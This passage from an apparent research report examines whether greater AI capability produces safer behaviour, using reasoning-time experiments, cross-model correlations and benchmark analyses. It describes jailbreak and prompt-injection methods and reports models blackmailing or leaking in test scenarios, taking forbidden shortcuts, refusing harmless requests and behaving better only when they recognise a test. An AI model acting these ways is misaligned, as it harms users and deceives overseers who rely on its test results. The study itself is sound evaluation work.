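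### Allowing for causes nobody measured

When a common cause may be missing, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the data-quality example, the analyst sees a total effect of 14, a rise in capability of 2 and a slope of 7. If hidden causes account for 1 of the 7 points, the true slope is 6 and the direct effect is 2. The direct effect is 4 if they account for 2 points, and 6 if they account for 3.

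Such guesses are easier to judge when they describe the hidden cause. Acharya and colleagues express its strength as the share of otherwise unexplained variance it explains in the mediator and in the outcome. If the remaining noise in safety has a variance of 8, data quality explains half of the unexplained variance in both capability and safety, and it biases the estimate by 4 points. A hidden cause that explained a tenth of each would bias it by only about 0.7 points. The analyst can compare these shares with those of measured variables. If the developer's identity explains a tenth of each, a hidden cause that explains half would have to be unusually important.

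For outcomes that either happen or do not, VanderWeele gives a formula for the most that a hidden cause could inflate a direct effect measured as a ratio:

*B* = *γλ* / (*γ* + *λ* − 1)

Here *γ* is the largest factor by which the hidden cause could raise the chance of the outcome among trained models of equal capability. *λ* is the largest factor by which any value of the hidden cause could be more common among trained models than among untrained models of equal capability. Dividing the estimated ratio by *B* gives the smallest direct effect consistent with those two guesses.

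Suppose that on a difficult test, after adjustment for capability, trained models behave safely 30% of the time and untrained models 20%, a ratio of 1.5. If *γ* and *λ* are both 2, *B* is 1.33 and the true ratio could be as low as 1.13, so some direct benefit would remain. *γ* and *λ* would both have to reach about 2.4 to remove it entirely. The formula assumes that the method does not affect the hidden cause, so it would not cover an unmeasured habit like checking.

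To judge which guess in a sensitivity analysis is right, the analyst needs separate evidence about how capability affects safety, ideally from experiments that change capability and little else. If that evidence showed that each unit of capability adds between 4 and 6 points, the direct effect in the 14-point example would lie between 2 and 6.

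## Evidence on whether capability makes models behave more safely

Ideally, researchers would test how capability affects safety by making one model more capable, changing nothing else, and checking whether it behaves more safely. The closest they have come is letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The model keeps the same knowledge and safety training, so different training cannot explain any change in its behaviour. Longer reasoning also raises models' scores on ordinary tests, so it is a gain in capability, though only of one kind.

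### Giving a model more time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, do more or less reasoning and recorded how often attacks worked. They did not use adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by including examples of them in its training.

In some tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage written by an attacker. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. The attack succeeded more often when the passage contained more misleading examples, but with any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks that planted instructions in a web page also stopped working in most settings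 once the model reasoned for long enough.

Human attackers also had a harder time. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried those attacks at the other four levels.

| | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
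| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. The testers did not know which level they were testing and tested the levels in random order, so their effort or growing experience is unlikely to explain the result.

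More reasoning did not protect models against every attack. When an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since answering a request may break no policy once the attacker has removed its harmful purpose, even if the grader still counts the answer as harmful. Some other attacks at first became more successful as reasoning increased, because a model with very little time to reason could not follow the attacker's pattern. Attackers could also weaken a model's defences by getting it to reason less.

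Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models. They directly controlled the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Over that range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in about 60% of cases to about 80%. Harmful requests were again the exception. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

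These gains depend on keeping the reasoning hidden. When Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning itself for unsafe text, longer reasoning made the models less safe. One model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each token has a chance *p* of revealing something the attacker wants, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens does so is

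1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The damage depends on the attacker's goal. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer omits it, but a model that repeats a planted instruction while reasoning and then ignores it may do no harm.

### Why some models gain more than others

Longer reasoning helped much less when models had to classify images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the images in one of Zaremba's tests fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and that the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can use extra computation to follow a safety rule only if its training has prepared it to make sense of the attacked input.

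McDonald and colleagues tested this idea on three models that answer questions about pictures. One had little or no training against altered images, one had a moderate amount, and one had a lot. An attacker changed a picture step by step to make each model produce a chosen sentence. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured how unlikely the model was to produce the attacker's sentence.

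After 300 steps, the instruction had raised this measure, on which higher is safer, from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most training. For the model with moderate training it rose only from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack on the remaining model succeeded despite the instruction. Similarly, the reasoning model InternVL 3.5 gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues retrained the part of it that processes images. Capability and safety training therefore reinforce each other here, as in the invented example where extra capability added 2 points of safety without safety training and 25 with it.

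### Why reasoning time is an imperfect stand-in for capability

A capability score mostly reflects differences in how developers built their models, including what the models know, whereas extra reasoning time adds no knowledge. Zaremba and colleagues contrast extra reasoning time with larger pretraining runs, which have brought limited improvements in resistance to attacks. They note that Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between pretraining compute and resistance to jailbreaks.

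More reasoning may also help in a way that other capability gains do not. Zaremba and colleagues argue that a model needs to tell instructions apart from other text, and needs a policy, knowledge of that policy and the ability to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the ability to apply the policy. Extra time gives a model a chance to check a request against rules it already has, whereas knowing more chemistry doesn't improve those rules and may give the model more dangerous things to say.

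In the mathematics tests, the safe answer was also the correct answer, so a model that solves problems more reliably will, almost by definition, resist the attack more often. That resistance is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to help a criminal.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models against nine requirements for how they deal with people, such as disclosing their identity. Extended reasoning did not reduce violations by itself. Both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned before answering, but Pro broke fewer requirements. An analyst could not have predicted this difference from the effect of reasoning time, so that effect is a poor substitute for *g*, the amount of safety that each unit of general capability adds in the earlier formulas.

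### Understanding what people want

A more specific argument in the objection to capability controls is that a model that understands people better should harm them less. It should also refuse fewer harmless requests, since it can tell that someone asking how to kill weeds is probably a gardener.

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a hospital robot and checked each for needless refusals. The average model refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 models refused fewer than 10%. The models that obeyed the fewest harmful instructions were Claude, GPT-5 and better Gemini models, and they refused no more harmless instructions than much less safe models did. They can evidently tell the two kinds of instruction apart, which more caution alone would not achieve. However, their developers may have trained them specifically to do this. Within a family of safe models, the more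 cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

Other comparisons show no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation (+0.21) between capability and helping with harmless requests that look dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that needless refusals rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12% for both. Refusal behavior differed more between model families than between generations or sizes within a family, which suggests, according to the study, that safety training matters more than scale.

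*HEARSAYBENCH* tests understanding more directly. Its 400 messages come from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solution, but they never say so. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may suggest an emergency visa that she cannot get. An AI judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 on whether the model understood the situation, whether the person could follow the advice, and how safe following it would be.

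Across the 15 models, average scores for understanding and safety correlate at 0.96. The four models with the lowest understanding scores average 2.5 on understanding and 2.0 on safety, while the other 11 average 4.0 and 2.8. The correlation is consistent with understanding making advice safer, but the stronger models also had different safety training, and the same judge produced both scores.

Understanding is not enough for safe advice. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.41 on understanding but only 3.08 on safety, and no model did better on safety. Many models identified that a person was in danger but still recommended contacting the police in places where the police were part of the danger. Progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol was also uneven. The score for avoiding physical harm rose from 2.73 to 3.48, while the score for avoiding punishment by family, employers or the community rose only from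 2.45 to 2.68.

The benchmark's "capability" score measures whether a person could follow the advice, not general ability. Every model scored lower on it than on understanding, by 24% on average. The gap was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, so better models are improving at turning what they understand into usable advice, but they have made less progress in making that advice safe.

### Knowledge and technical skill

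Greater factual knowledge may also make models safer, because people can come to harm by acting on false information. The best evidence comes from a study of political persuasion in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute took open models of different sizes and trained them all for conversation in the same way. A greater share of the larger models' claims were accurate.

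Among closed models, which developers had trained differently, greater scale instead tended to go with less accurate claims. The contrast suggests that scale makes claims more accurate when later training is the same, but that differences in later training can hide this effect. A correlation across commercial models would have missed the benefit or even given it the wrong sign.

A knowledgeable model can also avoid misleading people by declining to answer when it does not know. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to decline more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. Gemini declined most often on lottery results, less often on basketball and least often on financial markets, so it declined more on the kinds of question it answered less well. Other model families behaved differently, so models may need training before their ability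 to judge their own knowledge affects their behaviour.

In programming, safety depends partly on technical skill, since a programmer who does not know about a weakness cannot avoid it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared older and newer models and found that the newer ones wrote more secure code in every family. This qualifies an earlier conclusion by Cannavale and colleagues that models were becoming smarter but not safer, because security can improve even if it does so more slowly than general coding ability. Google's models improved the most in security, but their ability to write working code improved faster. People who use the code still benefit from the added security. The comparison cannot show how much of the security improvement came from skill, because developers may also have trained newer models specifically to write secure code.

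### Correlations across models

Capability might affect behaviour through many routes, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues measured the overall association in a July 2026 audit. They scored capability as the average of two tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science, and compared models' ranks on this average with their ranks on three outcomes.

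The three outcomes were how often a model completed retail customer-service tasks, how often it avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios designed to encourage such behavior, and how well it resisted three published jailbreak methods. The original models came out in 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues later expanded the sample for the two safety outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | Correlation with capability, expanded sample |
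| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding misaligned acts | −0.44 (21 models; 95% interval −0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (40 models; −0.54 to +0.22) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models; +0.03 to +0.60) |

More capable models were clearly better at completing tasks. In the original sample, they also appeared more likely to blackmail or leak, though the interval includes zero. There is stronger evidence that capability correlates less with avoiding misaligned acts than with task success. On the 20 models with both scores, the correlation was 1.00 lower, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48 lower.

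Capability correlates more positively with safe behaviour in the expanded sample, but the evidence for a real change is weak. The correlation with avoiding misaligned acts rose by 0.27 (interval −0.25 to +0.78), and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose by 0.26 (interval −0.14 to +0.69). The expanded sample includes the original models, so it is not an independent test.

The audit gives a good reason to distrust correlations from a few models. An early comparison of two safety benchmarks on seven models gave a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing danger were worse at refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

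Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in data, budgets and safety methods. Wang and colleagues did this for the six developers with at least four models each:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding misaligned acts | Number of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
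| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages are near zero, but they combine large positive and negative correlations. Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI put more effort into safety as their models improve, while other developers concentrate on capability. Chance could also produce much of the variation. If capability and safety were unrelated, the safety ranking of four models would still be the exact reverse of their capability ranking one time in 24.

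Models of similar capability can behave very differently. At about the same capability score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 only 19%. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding misaligned acts and over half in jailbreak resistance. After the same adjustment, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of +0.72, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Equally capable models therefore seem to differ consistently in their willingness to help with harmful tasks.

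Wang and colleagues do not treat these comparisons between developers as causal, because their capability score may miss the skills that matter for acting independently, there were only a few models from each developer, and some developers' models were too similar in capability to reveal much about its effect. A correlation near zero also does not prove that capability has no effect. Greater capability might make a model better at recognizing both the harm of blackmail and when blackmail would work, and the two effects could cancel.

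### Investment, safety training and release date

Some safety gains have been too fast for capability to plausibly explain. The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which make a system answer many kinds of harmful request, in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's defences against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a known method. Breaking the second system's defences took over seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. The institute attributes the strength of such defences mainly to how much effort and money companies spend on them. The defences include separate programs that monitor conversations, so much of the improvement may come from outside the model.

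Comparing only two systems cannot separate the effect of investment from that of capability. But the institute also found that the same model could be well defended against requests about biological weapons and poorly defended against other harmful requests. General capability cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases. Across a larger set of models, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks from a public competition (*R*² = 0.097).

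In small models, safety training can matter a lot even when the rest of the training stays the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) changed only the data that taught the models to behave safely. The models' average vulnerability fell from 0.49 to 0.25, although the researchers had predicted that it would rise.

Release date can also predict a model's behavior better than size does. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) showed this for Anthropic and OpenAI models, using 500 invented records of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Each model was shown the actions as its own and tested on whether it would continue them. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, avoided it about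 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger but slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think Haiku 4.5's more recent safety training is the likely reason.

They also offer less reassuring explanations. Newer models may be better at recognizing that someone else wrote the earlier actions, or that they are taking a test. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages were not its own. A model that refuses for this reason might still continue a harmful course of action it had started itself.

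However, newer models are not always safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families with jailbreaks and other attacks. Several models from the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability and training methods mattered more than size. The three safest models could all reason at length, yet models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from. Learning to reason evidently does not make a model safer if the training erodes its earlier safety training.

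Size seems to help within some model families. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size among Llama and Qwen models, whose smaller and larger versions probably share much of their training. But the small Phi-3.5-mini and the large Mixtral did not fit the pattern, so size did not reliably predict vulnerability across families.

The relationship between capability and sycophancy can reverse from one model generation to the next. On a scale where higher means more sycophantic, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.94 and the smaller Flash model at 1.71. In the next generation, Pro averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Both scores fell by more than the 0.07 gap between the new models. If greater capability always made models more sycophantic, or always made them less so, the larger model should have scored higher both times or lower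 both times.

### Which effects have support

Whether capability makes models behave more safely depends on the kind of behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest open model in Li and colleagues' tests, but its advice was the second least safe in *HEARSAYBENCH*. A single slope relating capability to "safety" would therefore be misleading even if researchers could measure it perfectly.

| Behaviour | Does capability improve it? | Main evidence |
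| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring planted instructions | Yes, with longer reasoning that stays hidden | Experiments by Zaremba and colleagues and Wu and colleagues |
| Making accurate claims | Probably | Larger open models with the same later training |
| Writing secure code | Probably, through technical skill | Improvement in every model family, though newer models differ in other ways too |
| Giving advice that is safe to follow | Possibly, up to a point | Safety rises with understanding but stays near 3 out of 5 for the best models |
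| Refusing harmful requests | Somewhat, but safety training and investment matter more | Mixed results from longer reasoning; tests by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Avoiding needless refusals | Unclear | Small or inconsistent differences between models |
| Avoiding flattery | Unclear | Opposite results in two generations of Gemini |
| Avoiding blackmail and other misaligned acts | Unclear, and possibly the reverse | Correlations from Wang and colleagues, with wide intervals |

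The mediator objection is therefore strongest for planted instructions and accurate claims, but even in those cases no experiment has established how much a given increase in general capability raises safety scores.

The objection is much weaker for misaligned acts, because researchers do not know whether capability reduces them. Controlling for capability may still be inaccurate, however, because the relationship between capability and safety across commercial models may reflect differences in safety training.

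## When capability changes the score but not the behaviour

A higher safety score is a real gain only if the model behaves more safely in ordinary use. In the 14-point example, ten points came through capability, and the calculation assumed that all ten were real. But capability can change a score without changing that behaviour. A weak agent may do no harm because it cannot carry out the task, a capable model may behave better because it notices that it is being tested, and some safety benchmarks mostly test knowledge. The risk of such false gains is a good reason to want a capability control.

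### Agents too weak to do harm

Some benchmarks, such as AgentHarm, count a failed harmful attempt as safe. Agents lose this credit as they become more capable, even if they are no more willing to do harm.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated incapacity from good judgement in AI agents that operate smartphones. They collected moments at which the agent's next action could spend money, expose private information or do other harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows that a paid subscription is required. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to subscribe without asking. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen also spends no money, but it hasn't shown good judgement.

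The table gives percentages for 684 moments, mostly from Chinese apps. The last column leaves out moments when the agent took neither the safe nor the unsafe action.

| Agent | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe, when it did either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
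| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

A benchmark that recorded only harmful actions would score AutoGLM 9B at 90.5%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, although AutoGLM took the safe action 19% of the time.

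Residualizing that score on capability would not help, because the relationship between the two is not linear. The weakest agent is harmless because it seldom does anything relevant, the strongest ones are harmless because they usually choose well, and the agents in between do the most harm. Across all eight agents, the share of harmless outcomes has a correlation of about −0.01 with success on ordinary tasks, so the fitted line is almost flat. AutoGLM would score 11.5 points above its predicted value, behind only Claude Opus 4.6. Among the other seven agents, the correlation is about 0.70.

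Tang and colleagues have good evidence that when an agent takes neither the safe nor the unsafe action, it usually lacks the ability to do either. An agent's success on ordinary tasks correlates at 0.906 with how often it took a relevant action, safe or unsafe. When they removed the screenshots at 200 of the moments, the agents looked safer because the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

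However, some useless actions have other causes. In 98 of 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user what to do when the answer key listed a different safe action. Counting these cases as safe lowers the correlation only to 0.873. Instructions also affect how often agents take useless actions. When Tang and colleagues told agents to ask for confirmation less often, Gemini's share of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%.

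### The cost of leaving out the failures

When Tang and colleagues leave out the useless actions, the correlation between ordinary ability and safety falls to 0.239. With only eight agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, which is too wide to show that the two are unrelated. The comparison is also flawed because the last column scores each agent only on the moments where it took a relevant action, and that set depends on the agent's own ability. Seed 2.0 Pro had about 500 such moments and AutoGLM about 195.

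Suppose two agents with identical judgement take a test with 40 easy moments and 60 hard ones. When they act, both choose safely 90% of the time at easy moments and 50% at hard ones. The weak agent can act only at the easy moments, so it scores 90%. The strong agent can act at all of them, so it scores (36 + 30) / 100 = 66%. The weak agent looks much safer because it never acts at the hard moments.

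This problem also arises in medical trials. If a new drug keeps very sick patients alive, survivors who took it may have a worse quality of life, on average, than survivors who did not. Principal stratification groups patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. Researchers can compare quality of life fairly only among patients who would survive either way, but they cannot identify these patients with certainty because each patient gets only one treatment.

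AI researchers are in a better position, because they can put two agents in the same moment and see whether both act. In the invented example, the easy moments are the only ones where both agents act, and both score 90% there. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out the hard moments, where only the strong agent can do harm.

The safety score depends heavily on which moments are included. MobileAgent 3.5 chose safely in 31.4% of its relevant actions overall, but in 80.0% of those in a subset of 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions were taps on well-separated parts of the screen. That subset excludes harmful requests that an agent should refuse outright, which MobileAgent almost never refused. AutoGLM took no relevant action at any of the 102 moments, so it has no score on that subset.

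### Lost ability that looks like misalignment

Incapacity can also make a model look worse than it is, as when fine-tuning damages its knowledge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the benchmark that flags large falls in capability, tested eight open models before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets that can cause broad misbehaviour. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and expresses each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

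change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, counts as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The benchmark also averages the change in accuracy on three tests, which cover science questions, mathematics and following instructions.

Ministral-3-14B had the largest average increase in misbehaviour, 0.565, and also lost 6.7 points of capability, so lost capability may explain part of the increase. But it cannot be the whole explanation across models. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3, yet their misbehaviour rose by almost the same amount, 0.217 and 0.220. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no increase in misbehaviour. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not produce the effect, although training on bad answers could damage a model's knowledge more than training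 on good ones.

The check is coarse. A model that lost 12 points in mathematics and none elsewhere would have an average loss of 4 and would not be flagged. The benchmark also leaves incoherent answers out of its misbehaviour rates, and Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, so its rates before and after fine-tuning cover different selections of answers, much as the phone agents' scores cover different moments. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully ruled out lost capability as an explanation. But because they report capability loss separately instead of subtracting it, readers can still see how much worse each model behaves.

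### Models that recognize a test

A capable model can get a better score than it deserves if it behaves well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves safely 60% of the time when it suspects nothing and 80% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a tenth of tests, it scores 62%. A more capable version that recognizes half of them scores 70%, though both versions behave safely 60% of the time in ordinary use. In general,

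score = *u* + *r*(*a* − *u*)

where *u* is the rate of safe behaviour when the model suspects nothing, *a* is the rate when it recognizes a test, and *r* is the share of tests it recognizes. If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, *r*(*a* − *u*) is the false part of the score. A researcher therefore needs to know how often models recognize tests and also how much this changes their behaviour.

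Recognition of tests tends to rise with capability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that internal activity differed more clearly between tests and ordinary use in larger models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within months.

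Model size may matter less for recognizing tests than later training. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. Some models relied mainly on the format of benchmark questions, and did little better than guessing when the format no longer distinguished tests from real transcripts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, likewise found signs that models recognize tests after pretraining alone, and stronger signs after fine-tuning.

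The most direct evidence that capability training raises recognition of tests comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026). During capability training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it suspected it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. But misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many of the tests, so more recognition did not bring a better score.

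What a model writes is also an unreliable measure of whether it recognizes a test. Forkast reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized the test less often, or just mentioned it less often. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Asking a model directly is also a problem because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself suggests a test.

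Anthropic looks for recognition inside the model instead. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked recognition to a substantive choice in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% with Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct the score, because the formula needs *a* − *u* as well as *r*.

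### Whether recognition improves behaviour

Experiments that add or remove recognition can estimate *a* − *u*, and some have found the effect critics fear. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described removing the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test. The model then behaved covertly more often, and inserting such reasoning made it do so less often. Neither change accounted for all of the behaviour, perhaps because editing the visible reasoning does not remove everything the model has inferred.

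In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a programming task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for the earlier Fable 5.1 the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between *a* and *u* was 27 points for the newer model and 4 for the older one. peralice calls the finding, which concerns a single task, tentative.

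Other experiments do not fit this picture. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. These models became more careful whenever the stakes seemed higher, whether or not they had reason to suspect a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal signs of recognition in two models and found no increase in self-preservation bias. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, suppressing recognition and strengthening it both lowered the bias from 33.2%, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model.

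*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and a wrong one harmed them. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For such a model, *a* is lower than *u*, so a correction that assumed recognition always raises the score would make the error larger.

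It therefore matters whether a model suspects a capability test or a safety test, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends counting the two separately. In its data, models refused more often when they mentioned either kind of test than when they mentioned neither. This correlation may not be causal, since an alarming request could prompt both the suspicion and the refusal.

Developers can also try to avoid the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method from OpenAI that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. This estimates *u* more directly because the conversations began as real ones.

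Another approach looks for odd patterns in the answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 192 models to estimate how hard each benchmark question is. A model that passes hard questions but fails ones that nearly every model passes has an unlikely pattern, even if its total looks normal. When the researchers instructed models to be especially cautious on part of a test, the method caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. Caution on every question leaves no odd pattern, so detecting it requires an earlier score for comparison. A model that adjusts its behaviour without instructions might also be harder to catch.

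### Safety benchmarks that test knowledge

TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model can score higher by learning more facts. Ren and colleagues describe the multiple-choice version as a rebranding of accuracy for chat models. They say much the same of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. GPQA's capabilities correlation is 77.7%.

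Small changes in a benchmark's design can determine whether it tests knowledge. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, which leave out the information needed to answer, so a model has to avoid guessing from stereotypes. Its unambiguous questions supply that information and mainly test reading comprehension. The capabilities correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for presenting results on the unambiguous questions as evidence of safety.

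Comparing a safety benchmark with the ordinary test it is based on can show how much the safety version adds. AdvGLUE takes questions from a standard language test and adds typos, distracting sentences and other changes meant to confuse a model. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the changes do little to separate the benchmark from general ability.

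Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation among models across eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. TruthfulQA belonged to a factor that was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses harmful requests (a correlation of 0.01). Averaging TruthfulQA with refusal benchmarks into one safety score would therefore make a gain in knowledge look like greater caution.

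More knowledge can still make a model safer, so whether a higher TruthfulQA score is a false safety gain depends on what the developer claims it shows. The score is reasonable evidence that the model has learned not to repeat certain misconceptions. It is poor evidence that the model is more honest, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest, and knowing the right answer doesn't make it honest.

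### Removing accuracy from a calibration score

When researchers know exactly how ability enters a score, they can remove it by definition, as Ren and colleagues do with the Brier score. That score measures the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Let *c* be the confidence a model gives an answer, and let *p* be the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

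Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if the model is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. The other is the refinement term, which shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right. Three invented models show how the terms can disagree:

| Model | Answers right | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
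| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
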